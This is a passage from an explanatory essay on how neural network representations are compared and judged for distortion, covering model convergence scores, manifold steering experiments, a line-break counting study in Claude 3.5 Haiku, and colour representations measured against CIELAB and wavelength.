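The overlap score also depends on the number of items. As Shi and colleagues increased a set of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, counting ten neighbours each time. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are more similar to it, so the test requires agreement on finer differences. Koepke and others had earlier taken a similar fall as a sign that models share only coarse structure, but when Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap hardly changed. With ten neighbours, the overlap rose from about 2 times to about 14 times the chance level. A score such as 0.16 therefore means little without the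 number of items and neighbours.

### Links, attributes and directions

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two contrasts. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two contrasts, the paper uses a global score that ignores distances, based on how many links two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all items into one network with the smallest total length. After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance predicts, and the overlap generally grew with capability. The paper concludes that models converge on relational structure, meaning which items are linked, both locally and globally.

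Shi and colleagues dispute that the convergence is global. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links that the models' trees shared. The other links also matched more often than chance, but there is no established trend with model size. This leaves little evidence that models converge beyond local neighbourhoods.

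You and colleagues then made both scores sensitive to distance. They put the two models' distances on a common scale and gave each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log(distance in one model ÷ distance in the other)| ÷ τ)

The smaller τ is, the more a mismatch costs. The table shows how much of each score remained:

| τ | Weight of a link with a 10 percent mismatch | Neighbour overlap left | Tree overlap left |
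|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At the setting in the last row, a link counts for almost nothing if the distances differ by 10 percent, so even small differences could produce the sharp drop there. The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if shared links typically differed in length by 10 to 20 percent, which is not much. This is a rough estimate because the scores come from the best layers and include the correction for chance. Stronger evidence against a common geometry is that the advantage of more capable models faded as You and colleagues required closer agreement on distances. The scores also cover only shared links, so they don't measure distances between items that aren't linked.

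Bangachev and colleagues propose an explanation for why models can agree on which concepts are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, each object has a short list of attributes, and a model represents the object by adding up one direction per attribute, with a weight for each, plus some noise. Every model uses the same list for a given object, but the directions, weights and noise differ between models. A robin shares more attributes with a sparrow than with a penguin, so most models will place "robin" closer to "sparrow", but how much closer depends on the weights each model gives the attributes.

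One test of this used sparse autoencoders to split 30 representations of the same items into separate components. These components usually shared more neighbours across models than the original vectors did, especially between images and text. Because of Watanabe's theorem, the lists of attributes can't include every possible one, so the models would have to share a selection.

A third proposal is that models share directions. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, asked whether the step from "cat" to "dog" points the same way in different models. They compared 44 vision and language models. For each model, they reduced the number of dimensions and whitened the vectors, so that they varied equally in all directions. They then rotated one model's space onto the other's, using some of the items, and tested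 the match on the rest. These are the average cosines for concepts:

| Models compared | Same concept in both models | Same step in both models |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| A vision and a language model | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The agreement between steps was close to zero in untrained networks. Steps agree better than positions partly because shifting all of a model's vectors by the same amount leaves the steps unchanged. Language models agree fairly well with each other (a cosine of 0.91, or an angle of about 24 degrees) but only loosely with vision models (0.49, or about 61 degrees).

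This is good evidence that the models have learned related information, but it doesn't show whether their original distances agree. If one model stretched an axis tenfold, whitening would remove the stretch, which is the distortion we wanted to measure. Shang and colleagues also say they have not shown that their shared geometry is the only one compatible with high performance.

### Same neighbours, different distances

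A small example shows how little a consensus on neighbours settles. One model places four items on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 30:

| Pair | Distance in the first model | Distance in the second | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second item | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second and third | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First and third | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Third and fourth | 4 | 27 | 6.75 |
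| Second and fourth | 6 | 29 | 4.83 |
| First and fourth | 7 | 30 | 4.29 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the distortion factor is 6.75. Most of the other scores don't reflect this difference either. The distances are in the same order, so a rank-based RSA gives 1. The minimum spanning trees have the same links, and all steps point the same way because the items lie on a line. Even CKA is 0.90. If the last item were at 3,000 instead of 30, the factor would be about 750, but the nearest neighbours would still be the same.

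(Directions are more informative when the items don't lie on a line. If all steps between them pointed in exactly the same directions in both models, the two shapes would be identical up to scale. The measured steps are far from exact agreement, however.)

Real models differ by more than this. Shi and colleagues tested whether an increasing function could turn a language model's distances into a vision model's, as one could for the four items. It explained almost no more than a straight-line formula did, so the models' distances differ in order as well as size.

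Nor would perfect learning guarantee equal distances. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive learners that learn from the same idealised world but with different training objectives. If D is the squared distance between two items for the first learner, the second learner's is

2 × (1 − exp(−D ÷ 2t))

where t is a constant of that world. With t = 0.5, distances of 1 and 2 for the first learner become 1.12 and 1.40 for the second, so the distortion factor is at least 1.6. With enough data, the learners agree on the order of all distances, but more data doesn't bring the distances themselves together. A common geometry would need a common objective as well as a common world.

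If models agree only on which concepts are neighbours, their consensus can show that a representation has misplaced a neighbour but not that its distances are wrong. A model that put March next to September would depart from a consensus that puts March next to February and April. But a logarithmic spacing of years, like GPT-2 small's, keeps each year's nearest neighbours, so it would fit a consensus on neighbours.

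Even for neighbours, comparing two models proves little. When two models share, on average, only 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours, a neighbour that appears in just one of them is not unusual. A researcher would have to pool many models and count only the neighbours that most of them share.

### Does agreement show that the models are right?

If later work did establish a consensus, on neighbours or even on distances, the best argument for trusting it would be that separate models, like separate witnesses, are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose two models independently identify the city nearest to a given city half the time, and otherwise pick one of 1,000 wrong cities at random. They will agree on the right city 25 percent of the time and on the same wrong city only 0.025 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are almost certainly right.

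The argument depends on the models' errors being independent, and comparisons between image and text models come closest to meeting that condition. The DINO models learn from images without captions, and Llama 3 learns from text. Shang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.306 between the steps from item to item in DINO and the corresponding steps in Llama 3. The average was nearly the same, 0.311, for CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, so the agreement doesn't depend on the vision model having seen text. Because pixels and words are very different kinds of evidence, the simplest explanation for the agreement is that both come from the same things.

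But shared errors can undo this argument. Suppose that for one city in five, a popular mistake leads both models to the same wrong answer. They then agree on the right city 20 percent of the time and on a wrong one about 20 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right only about half the time. People share errors too. Most of the Americans asked wrongly placed San Diego west of Reno, even though each relied on their own memory.

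Models can share errors because their training texts overlap and most of them are transformers. A bias toward simple solutions would also make them more alike, whether or not those solutions are true. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, which could also produce convergence.

Images aren't fully independent of text either, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about. For example, Huh and colleagues computed how often colours occur together in small photographs and compared the result with how language models represent colours. Both arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. But cameras imitate the human eye, and the text was written by people who see colour with that eye, so both arrangements reflect how people see colour. Human colour perception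 distorts the physics of light. Red is close to violet on the colour wheel, although their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum.

Departing from the consensus isn't always a fault, since a model may capture information that others miss. Shang and colleagues split representations into a part that many models share and a part specific to each. DINO, for example, captures fine visual detail that CLIP misses. When they added DINO's vectors to a small version of CLIP and also changed how it handles text, the model's score on a test of visual detail rose from 19.3 to 26.0 percent. If the consensus were the standard, the extra detail that DINO captures would count as distortion.

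### What would the models be right about?

The proof does little to establish what the converged geometry describes. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be just a label that connects a picture with a word, without any physical meaning. In a footnote, they suggest that the pattern of which labels occur together could itself be the Platonic reality. If so, a representation is correct when it reproduces those co-occurrences. This is the same kind of standard as the statistics of the training data, with events in place of words. It has the same limitation, because a representation can copy the co-occurrences exactly and still distort the calendar.

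The pattern also depends on how close in time two events must be to count as occurring together. With a one-hour window, breakfast and coffee go together, but with a one-year window nearly everything occurs with nearly everything else, so all PMI values are close to zero. The world doesn't determine which window to use, so even the ideal geometry involves a choice.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the more general objection that correlation alone doesn't determine what an internal state represents, a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1987. Suppose a state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The horse counts as an error only if the state represents dogs. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and on that reading the system never makes a mistake. It also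 correlates with the pattern of light that reaches the camera. Comparing the system with a second one that has the same states wouldn't help, because the same question arises for both.

This matters for distortion, because we can only call a point misplaced if we know what it should stand for. Researchers settle part of the question themselves when they enter the word "March", record the vector and treat it as the point for the month. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that two models place the same inputs in similar ways, but much more to weaken the claim that their geometry represents reality. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They think we would need to know what a model uses its internal states for to support a stronger one.

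### Telling the world from the text

Researchers could use places and years to test what models are converging on, because we can measure the world separately there. Many results that seem relevant can't show whether models are converging on the world or on the text. For example, Bangachev and colleagues found that text models agree more closely on frequent words than on rare ones, even when they compared only single-token words or only words of one part of speech. The disagreement grew roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √frequency, as one would expect if models estimate frequent words more precisely. But language models learn about the world through text, so more text should improve their agreement in either case.

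Cases where the world and the text differ are more informative. For example, Karkada and colleagues' curve of years from Wikipedia has kinks at the heavily covered world wars. If language models have similar kinks, then as the models improve, the kinks should shrink if the models are converging on the world, and match those in the text more exactly if they are converging on the text. Huh and colleagues predict that larger models will exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately, not that the biases will disappear, which suggests convergence on the text.

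A researcher could also train models on texts with different biases, such as newspapers from several countries that each report mostly on their own region. If the models converge on the world, further training should make them more alike and bring them closer to the map, but if they converge on text, each should settle on the distances in its own newspapers and remain different from the others. Another check would use measurements that don't depend on anyone's choice of words. For example, the researcher could compare a language model's arrangement of cities with how similar the cities' climates are according to a model trained only on weather records.

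Manhattan would allow a stricter experiment because its whole street map is known. Following Vafa and colleagues, a researcher could train several models on routes through the city and add a different false street to each model's data. The streets that most models represent would presumably all be real. If every model's data instead included the same false street, the models would probably represent that one too.

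## Can the model's own use of a representation be the standard?

We could judge a model's representation by how the model uses it, instead of comparing it with something outside the model, such as maps, word counts, people's judgments or other models. If the model places February close to March and far from August, its output for February should be similar to its output for March and different from its output for August. By this standard, which doesn't require us to decide how similar two months really are, a representation is distorted if the distances between its points don't match the differences those points make to the model's output.

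### Measuring differences in behaviour

A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token. The Hellinger distance measures how much two such lists, p and q, differ. We take the square root of every probability and then measure the straight-line distance, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

Hellinger distance = √(½ × sum of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no token has a positive probability in both.

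Suppose a model answers questions about the seasons, such as which season comes two after winter. It assigns a probability of 0.81 to the right answer, 0.09 to each neighbouring season and 0.01 to the opposite season.

| Right answer | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Summer | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Autumn | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

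The square roots are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance between the spring and summer lists is 0.63, and the distance between the spring and autumn lists is 0.80. The reference geometry is therefore a ring, but opposite seasons are only about 1.3 times as far apart as neighbouring ones. The ring depends entirely on the model's uncertainty. If the model gave every answer a probability of 1, all the distances would be 1, and a representation with the four seasons at equal distances would be faithful.

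The reference distance between two concepts also depends on the question. If we ask how many days a month has, January and March lead to the same answer, so the distance between them is close to zero. A researcher who uses this standard has to choose a set of tasks and decide how much each one counts. This brings back Goodman's problem of respects, but in a milder form, because we can at least observe which tasks people give the model.

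*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) weighted by pᵢ. It depends on the order of the two lists, so it is not strictly a distance. For example, it is 0.37 from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) but 0.51 in the other direction. The paper covers only the last step of a model, which turns the final vector into probabilities, and leaves the geometry of earlier layers to future work.

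Using output distances as the reference only partly solves the problem of stretched axes. Stretching a hidden axis and compensating in the next matrix leaves the reference geometry unchanged but still changes the distortion factor.

We could avoid this by also measuring distances between the hidden points by their effects on the output. The layer that computes 2 times the first coordinate plus 3 times the second returns 0 for both (0, 0) and (3, −2), so if nothing else uses these vectors, the distance between them would be zero instead of 3.6. But every representation would then have a distortion factor of 1 by definition. A researcher can use this standard to detect distortion only if they define the distances in the representation without looking at the outputs.

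### Weekdays along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They took the vector at the last token in layer 28, late in the network, and averaged the vectors of all questions with the same answer. They kept the 64 directions in which the vectors varied most and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew another curve through the average output probabilities, after taking square roots.

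For weekdays and months, both curves closed into loops. The outputs formed a loop because, as in the seasons example, most of the probability that did not go to the correct day went to the days next to it. Letters and ages produced open curves.

Wurgaft and colleagues then compared distances in the activations with path lengths along the output curve:

| Answers | Correlation for path length in the activations | Correlation for straight-line distance |
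|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric up to scale. I think the correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look. Both age curves pass through 91 ages in numerical order. If the steps along each curve are roughly equal, path length on both curves grows in proportion to the difference in age, so the correlation is close to 1. This would happen even if the 91 averages were random points, because random points in 64 dimensions are about equally far apart. Running the same analysis on random points would show how much of the 0.999 comes from the method.

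The straight-line distances are also at a disadvantage, because the table compares them with path lengths. When a model is confident, the direct Hellinger distances between the outputs for 20 and 30 and between those for 20 and 90 are both close to 1, so only the path length keeps growing as the numbers get further apart. It would be fairer to compare straight-line distances between activations with direct distances between outputs.

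### Moving the activations

The interventions are better evidence. To steer the model from Tuesday to Friday, for example, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation at layer 28 with points along a path between the two averages and let the model finish its computation. When the path followed the curve, the most probable answer moved from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. When the path was a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and tokens unrelated to the concept sometimes became more probable than any answer of the right kind.

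They measured how far the outputs on each path departed from the outputs that the model produces without intervention:

| Answers | Departure along the curve | Departure along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked in the other direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, but the resulting path bent towards the activation curve. It fit that curve moderately well for weekdays, months and letters (R² between 0.75 and 0.78) and less well for ages (0.47). Straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

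The comparison of the two kinds of steering was not quite fair. On the curved path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 components in which they had fitted the curve and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, but on the straight path they replaced the whole activation. Some of the odd outputs may therefore come from erasing other information about the prompt. Using the same 64 components for both paths would show whether they do.

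Another experiment assigned arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid. The prompt listed about 2,000 words in the order in which a random walk visited them. Path lengths on the sheet of activations again matched those on the sheet of outputs (a correlation of 0.99, against 0.90 for straight lines). Steering along one dimension of the sheet moved the predictions up or down the grid and left the column almost unchanged. The words have no grid arrangement in ordinary text, so the model must have constructed it from the prompt. The sheet was bent into a dome, probably because a random walk visits the middle of a grid more often than the edges. The bend is a distortion if the grid is the standard, but the outputs had a similar geometry.

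A further result, from a network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, shows how easily the standard becomes circular. Path lengths correlated at 0.99 with the "behaviour" and straight lines at only 0.06. But the probabilities that served as behaviour were calculated from the distances between the activations and the average activation for each position. A close match between the two geometries was therefore partly built in. (The blurred frames along the straight path are independent evidence, because the network itself produced them.)

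*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by the research company Goodfire of its own study, notes that the geometries of representation and behaviour did not have to align. Stretching an axis of the hidden space changes the geometry of the representation, but behaviour stays the same if later weights compensate. The alignment found in language models is therefore an empirical finding about trained networks.

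### An estimate with a mean and a spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that the model never states in its answer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). This model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a histogram of its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the histogram closely matched the distribution from which the list was drawn.

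When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation and keeping the mean at 500 produced a second curve. They then tried to raise the mean in the model's output from 300 to 500. Steering in a straight line, by adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700, raised the mean but also made the histogram much wider. Steering along the first curve raised the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. The straight-line method here added a vector to the existing activation instead of replacing it, so erased information can't explain the difference. An independent reproduction gave the same result for both kinds of steering.

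The straight line between 300 and 700 is therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour between those values. The line's midpoint doesn't produce the output that the model would give for a list with a mean of 500 and the original spread.

### How information is laid out and how it is read

Sarfati and colleagues also separate two geometries. One is the layout of the activations for different means. The other is the set of directions along which a linear probe can tell those means apart. The probes they trained to distinguish nine means were 99 percent accurate at the last layer. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, but a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction worked for every pair.

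They compare this with a map of the world. The shapes of the continents show where there is land. Borders, climate zones and elevation are properties we read off at each place, and they have their own layout. A straight line on the map can separate Australia from New Zealand, but no straight line separates Belgium from the Netherlands, because each has enclaves inside the other.

Whether a representation counts as distorted can depend on which part of it the model uses. The positions (0, 0), (1, 10) and (2, 0) badly distort the distances between the three towns, but a layer that reads only the first coordinate gets exactly the right distances, so the zigzag doesn't affect its computation. Another layer might read the second coordinate, perhaps because it carries information about the towns' size.

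A probe shows how someone could read the activations, but a researcher has to change the activations to find out how the model uses them. When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations along a single direction taken from the probes, the histogram again lost its shape. When they let the direction change smoothly along the curve, the spread stayed about the same, but only for means between roughly 300 and 500. The details of the probes are less certain than the steering results. The reproduction confirmed that neighbouring probes point in similar directions, but its estimates of probes for intermediate means, based on their neighbours, were much less accurate than the original ones, even with the original code.

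### Why a bent curve can be useful

The curves in these experiments bend through more dimensions than a list of weekdays or ages seems to need. Modell and colleagues suggest this is because each layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums of its input, and a weighted sum can express more functions of a quantity when the curve representing that quantity is bent.

Let z be a number between 0 and 1. If a model represents z as a point on a straight line, a weighted sum plus a constant can only produce functions of the form a + bz, which rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. Now suppose that the model represents z as the point (z, z²). A weighted sum can then produce any function of the form a + bz + cz², including the squared distance from the middle of the interval:

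(z − 0.5)² = 0.25 − z + z²

The weights are −1 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, with a constant of 0.25.

| z | Point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.25 |

If the points lay on a straight line, no weighted sum could produce this result, because it falls and then rises again. Adding z³ and higher powers makes more functions available, but each power requires another dimension.

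If z itself is the reference, the bend counts as distortion. For any two values z and w, the curve stretches the distance between them by a factor of √(1 + (z + w)²). This factor is close to 1 for pairs near 0 and close to 2.24 for pairs near 1, so the distortion factor over the whole interval is about 2.24. The straight line has a factor of 1, but a researcher who straightened the curve to remove the distortion would also remove the model's ability to read off the distance from the middle with a weighted sum.

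The same reasoning suggests a possible use for the saddle shape of the months. On a flat circle, a weighted sum has the same average for every pair of opposite months, so it can't be high for both March and September, the months of the equinoxes, and low for both June and December. The twice-yearly wave that produces the saddle makes such a pattern possible. Karkada and colleagues traced that wave to the statistics of text, so it needn't have arisen because the model benefits from it. Modell and colleagues offer their account as a working hypothesis.

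### Counting the characters in a line

The clearest example of a model using a bent curve comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents this running count as a position on a curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare tokens, then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left.

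A simplified example shows why a curve helps. A count of c characters sits at an angle of c degrees on a unit circle, and a line width of w characters sits at w degrees. An attention head compares vectors by taking their dot product. If it first rotates the count by 5 degrees, the dot product is the cosine of w − c − 5 degrees, which is largest when five characters are left. If the positions were on a straight line through the origin, their dot product would grow with the count and the width and would not peak at any particular gap.

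To predict whether to break the line, the model then arranges its estimates of the space left and the length of the next word at right angles, so that a single straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the role of these structures by intervening on them, and they found character sequences that disrupt the count, much like optical illusions. The bends in the curve are part of how the model computes the result, though a researcher who saw only the curve might call it a distorted number line.

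### Making distant domains comparable

Bending could also make unrelated-looking concepts easier to compare. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) examined how Google's Gemma 2 2B represents 18 terms for water, such as "icy water", "steam" and "snow", and the corresponding temperatures. They looked at steps within each domain, such as from icy to boiling water or from 1 °C to 100 °C, and used rank-based RSA to compare the relations among the water steps with those among the temperature steps.

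The correlation was 0.62, far above what shuffling the pairing of words and temperatures produces (0.31 on average). Shuffled scores are above zero because moves that share an endpoint resemble each other anyway. The moves were almost at right angles across the two domains (an average cosine of 0.07). The model thus arranges water and temperature in partly the same way but in different directions.

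Cowley and colleagues found similar matches for three common metaphors, including argument as war, where "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". The results held in two larger models. The matches were less clear for professions. Only 2 of 10 pairs matched better than chance, even though a doctor's patient corresponds to a lawyer's client.

Cowley and colleagues speculate that a domain bends because it has to stay comparable with several others at once. If so, the terms for water might look distorted when considered alone, and the bends would make sense only together with temperature and whatever else the model compares with water. But the experiment doesn't show that the model makes such comparisons. They say that showing this would require tracing the computation, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

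### Consistent with itself and wrong about the world

A model could represent San Diego as west of Reno and give directions to match. Its representation would fit its behaviour, but both would be wrong. If behaviour were the only standard, a consistent model could never count as mistaken.

Comparing Llama's activations with its own outputs would not show whether its estimates of the mean are accurate. In one experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. After another 1,000 numbers, an ideal observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one unchanging bell curve would expect a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. Llama's estimate of the mean moved quickly to 700, and its spread soon returned to about 100. These estimates were wrong by the observer's standard, but they described the new numbers better because the observer's assumption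 was false. We need to know where the numbers came from to see this.

I think the objection is right, but it only shows that behaviour can't be the standard for accuracy. Behaviour can still reveal a mismatch between how a model arranges a concept and how it uses it. That matters to anyone who relies on distances between representations, for example to group concepts, steer a model or decide which stored vectors are similar enough to discard. A model whose representations of cities match the map perfectly could still have this mismatch if its later layers responded strongly to small differences in location within Europe and hardly at all to large ones within Asia.

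This standard is of little use for embedding models used in search. The search program ranks texts by the cosine between their vectors, so there is no separate behaviour to check the distances against. Judging whether the ranking is good requires human judgments or facts.

This standard is also hard to apply to abstract concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which the answer is a weekday or an age, so the geometry of the concept appears directly in the output. They acknowledge that the geometry might be much harder to infer from behaviour for something like persuasion or sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. To infer it for justice, a researcher would have to compare whole answers to many questions.

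### An experiment that could find a distortion

By this standard, a distortion factor of 3 means that the same distance in the activations can correspond to a change in output three times as large for one pair of concepts as for another. To find out whether the activations cause the difference, a researcher has to change them and measure the output.

The years in GPT-2 small would be a good test, because recent years take up much more of the curve than early ones. The researcher would first fix the layer and the curve without looking at the outputs, then choose prompts whose continuation depends on the year, such as sentences about who was in office or which inventions existed. They would then move the activation the same short distance along the curve, once near 1905 and once near 1994, and measure the Hellinger distance between the outputs before and after each move. Steps of the same length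 in random directions would show how much the output changes when an intervention is unrelated to the year.

If equal steps along the curve change the output by equal amounts everywhere, the model responds more strongly to a one-year difference in the 1990s, where years are farther apart, than in the 1900s. The uneven spacing then matches how the model uses the curve. If a step near 1905 changes the output several times as much as an equal step near 1994, the extra length in the 1990s has little effect on the output, and by the model's own standard the curve is distorted.

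## How does the verdict on one concept change with the standard?

A model's representation of colour words can pass one standard and fail another even when the measurements are correct. If it places red close to violet, it matches the colour wheel but not the spectrum, where the two are at opposite ends. Words for occupations raise a different conflict, between how many women do a job and how closely a model should associate it with women.

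### Five hues on a circle

Suppose a model places red, yellow, green, blue and violet at equal intervals on a circle, and we measure distance along the circle. Neighbouring hues, including violet and red, are one step apart. If the standard is a hue circle with the same five equal steps, the distance between every pair of hues is stretched by the same factor, so the distortion factor is 1.

The next reference is wavelength, with round values of 650 nm for red, 580 for yellow, 530 for green, 460 for blue and 410 for violet.

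| Pair | Steps on the circle | Difference in wavelength (nm) | Stretch (steps per 100 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 1 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Yellow and green | 1 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Green and blue | 1 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Blue and violet | 1 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Violet and red | 1 | 240 | 0.42 |
| Red and green | 2 | 120 | 1.67 |
| Yellow and blue | 2 | 120 | 1.67 |
| Green and violet | 2 | 120 | 1.67 |
| Blue and red | 2 | 190 | 1.05 |
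| Violet and yellow | 2 | 170 | 1.18 |

The largest stretch is 4.8 times the smallest, so the same circle has a distortion factor of 4.8. Most of this comes from the pair violet and red. Without violet, the factor would be 1.9.

The two references differ by a factor of 4.8, so any representation, even a better model's, must be distorted by a factor of about 2.2 or more relative to at least one of them.

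There is also no physical reason to prefer wavelength to frequency, which puts the hues in the same order but spaces them differently. With frequency, the circle's factor would be about 5.5. Many colour words, such as pink, brown and grey, don't match any single wavelength, and a screen produces yellow by mixing red and green light. We could instead compare the full spectra that surfaces reflect, but two surfaces with different spectra can look identical, and people would call them by the same name.

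### Colour words in language models

Most studies of colour in language models use a human standard, usually the colour space CIELAB. Its three axes are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow, and the distances between colours are meant to match the differences people see.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared CIELAB with BERT and two similar models. They used the 18 terms that Americans chose most often when naming 330 colour samples, and placed each term in CIELAB at the average position of the samples people gave that name. For each model, they averaged each term's vectors over simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red". BERT's best layer had a Kendall's τ of 0.24, which means that BERT and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike about 62 percent of the time.

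RoBERTa reached 0.33 when given the colour word alone, but scores in that set-up varied widely between layers (BERT's average was 0.01), so the best layer's score may be partly luck. FastText, which ignores the sentence, scored 0.23, almost the same as BERT. Vectors made from co-occurrence counts scored between 0.11 and 0.17. Simple text statistics therefore seem to be enough to produce much of the match with human colour perception.

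A linear formula recovered the CIELAB coordinates much better. It explained up to 78 percentage points more of their variation than when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the coordinates. But as with places and dates, a good fit shows only that the information is present. The co-occurrence counts scored 70 to 72 points on the same test.

The models' representations of warm colours matched CIELAB better than those of cool colours. The match was also better for colour words that appear less often in fixed expressions such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", where the colour describes nothing visible. A model that places "red" badly by the human standard may therefore accurately reflect how people write. None of these tests compared the models' distances with those in the text, so they can't show whether it does.

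Modell and colleagues used the hue circle as the reference for the loop of colours they found in OpenAI's text embeddings. They consider it only weakly plausible that the loop is isometric to the hue circle. Their selection of colours also favoured a ring, because they left out names for dull and very bright colours. Greys lie in the middle of CIELAB, so the remaining vivid colours would surround an empty centre there too. The loop closes between red and purple, where the spectrum is open. This is evidence against an arrangement by wavelength, but they didn't measure the fit with wavelength.

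### Where in the model the colours match

Two studies from 2026 tracked how models represent colour from layer to layer. In one, *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four models prompts that contained a colour's hex code, such as #9B081A. They took the vector at the last token, computed cosine dissimilarities between colours, and compared these with human similarity judgments using representational similarity analysis (RSA) and a Procrustes score. In the early layers, the colours formed only fragments of a pattern. A ring much like the human colour wheel appeared in the early-middle layers and then weakened. In Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, the match with human judgments briefly recovered in later layers before falling again.

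These prompts contain no colour words. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so a model could place similar codes close together from the digits alone. Comparing the models with the distances between the codes' red, green and blue values would show how much of the ring comes from the codes.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used people's own descriptions of colours, such as "dark green" or "dull teal". They averaged the vectors over all tokens of a description and compared the similarities with CIELAB by a version of CKA. These are the scores for samples of 122 English descriptions:

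| Model | CKA at the best layer | CKA at the last layer | Best layer (average over samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

In three of the five models, the match with human perception was best at layer 0, which holds the starting vectors before any computation. Singh and Chopra's later peak is compatible with this, because a model has to combine the digits of a hex code before it can represent the colour, while the word "green" has a useful vector from the start.

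The high scores at layer 0 may partly reflect shared words. "Dark green" and "light green" share a token, so their averages are similar, and the colours also look alike. Descriptions with a basic colour term like "green" had best scores of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the others. Loyola and colleagues attribute the difference to such terms evoking standard colour categories. A score based only on the words two descriptions share would help distinguish these explanations.

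The scores also depend on sample size. With up to 1,000 descriptions instead of 122, the last layers scored only 0.02 to 0.10. Chance raises CKA more when there are fewer items, so the already low scores in the table probably overstate the match.

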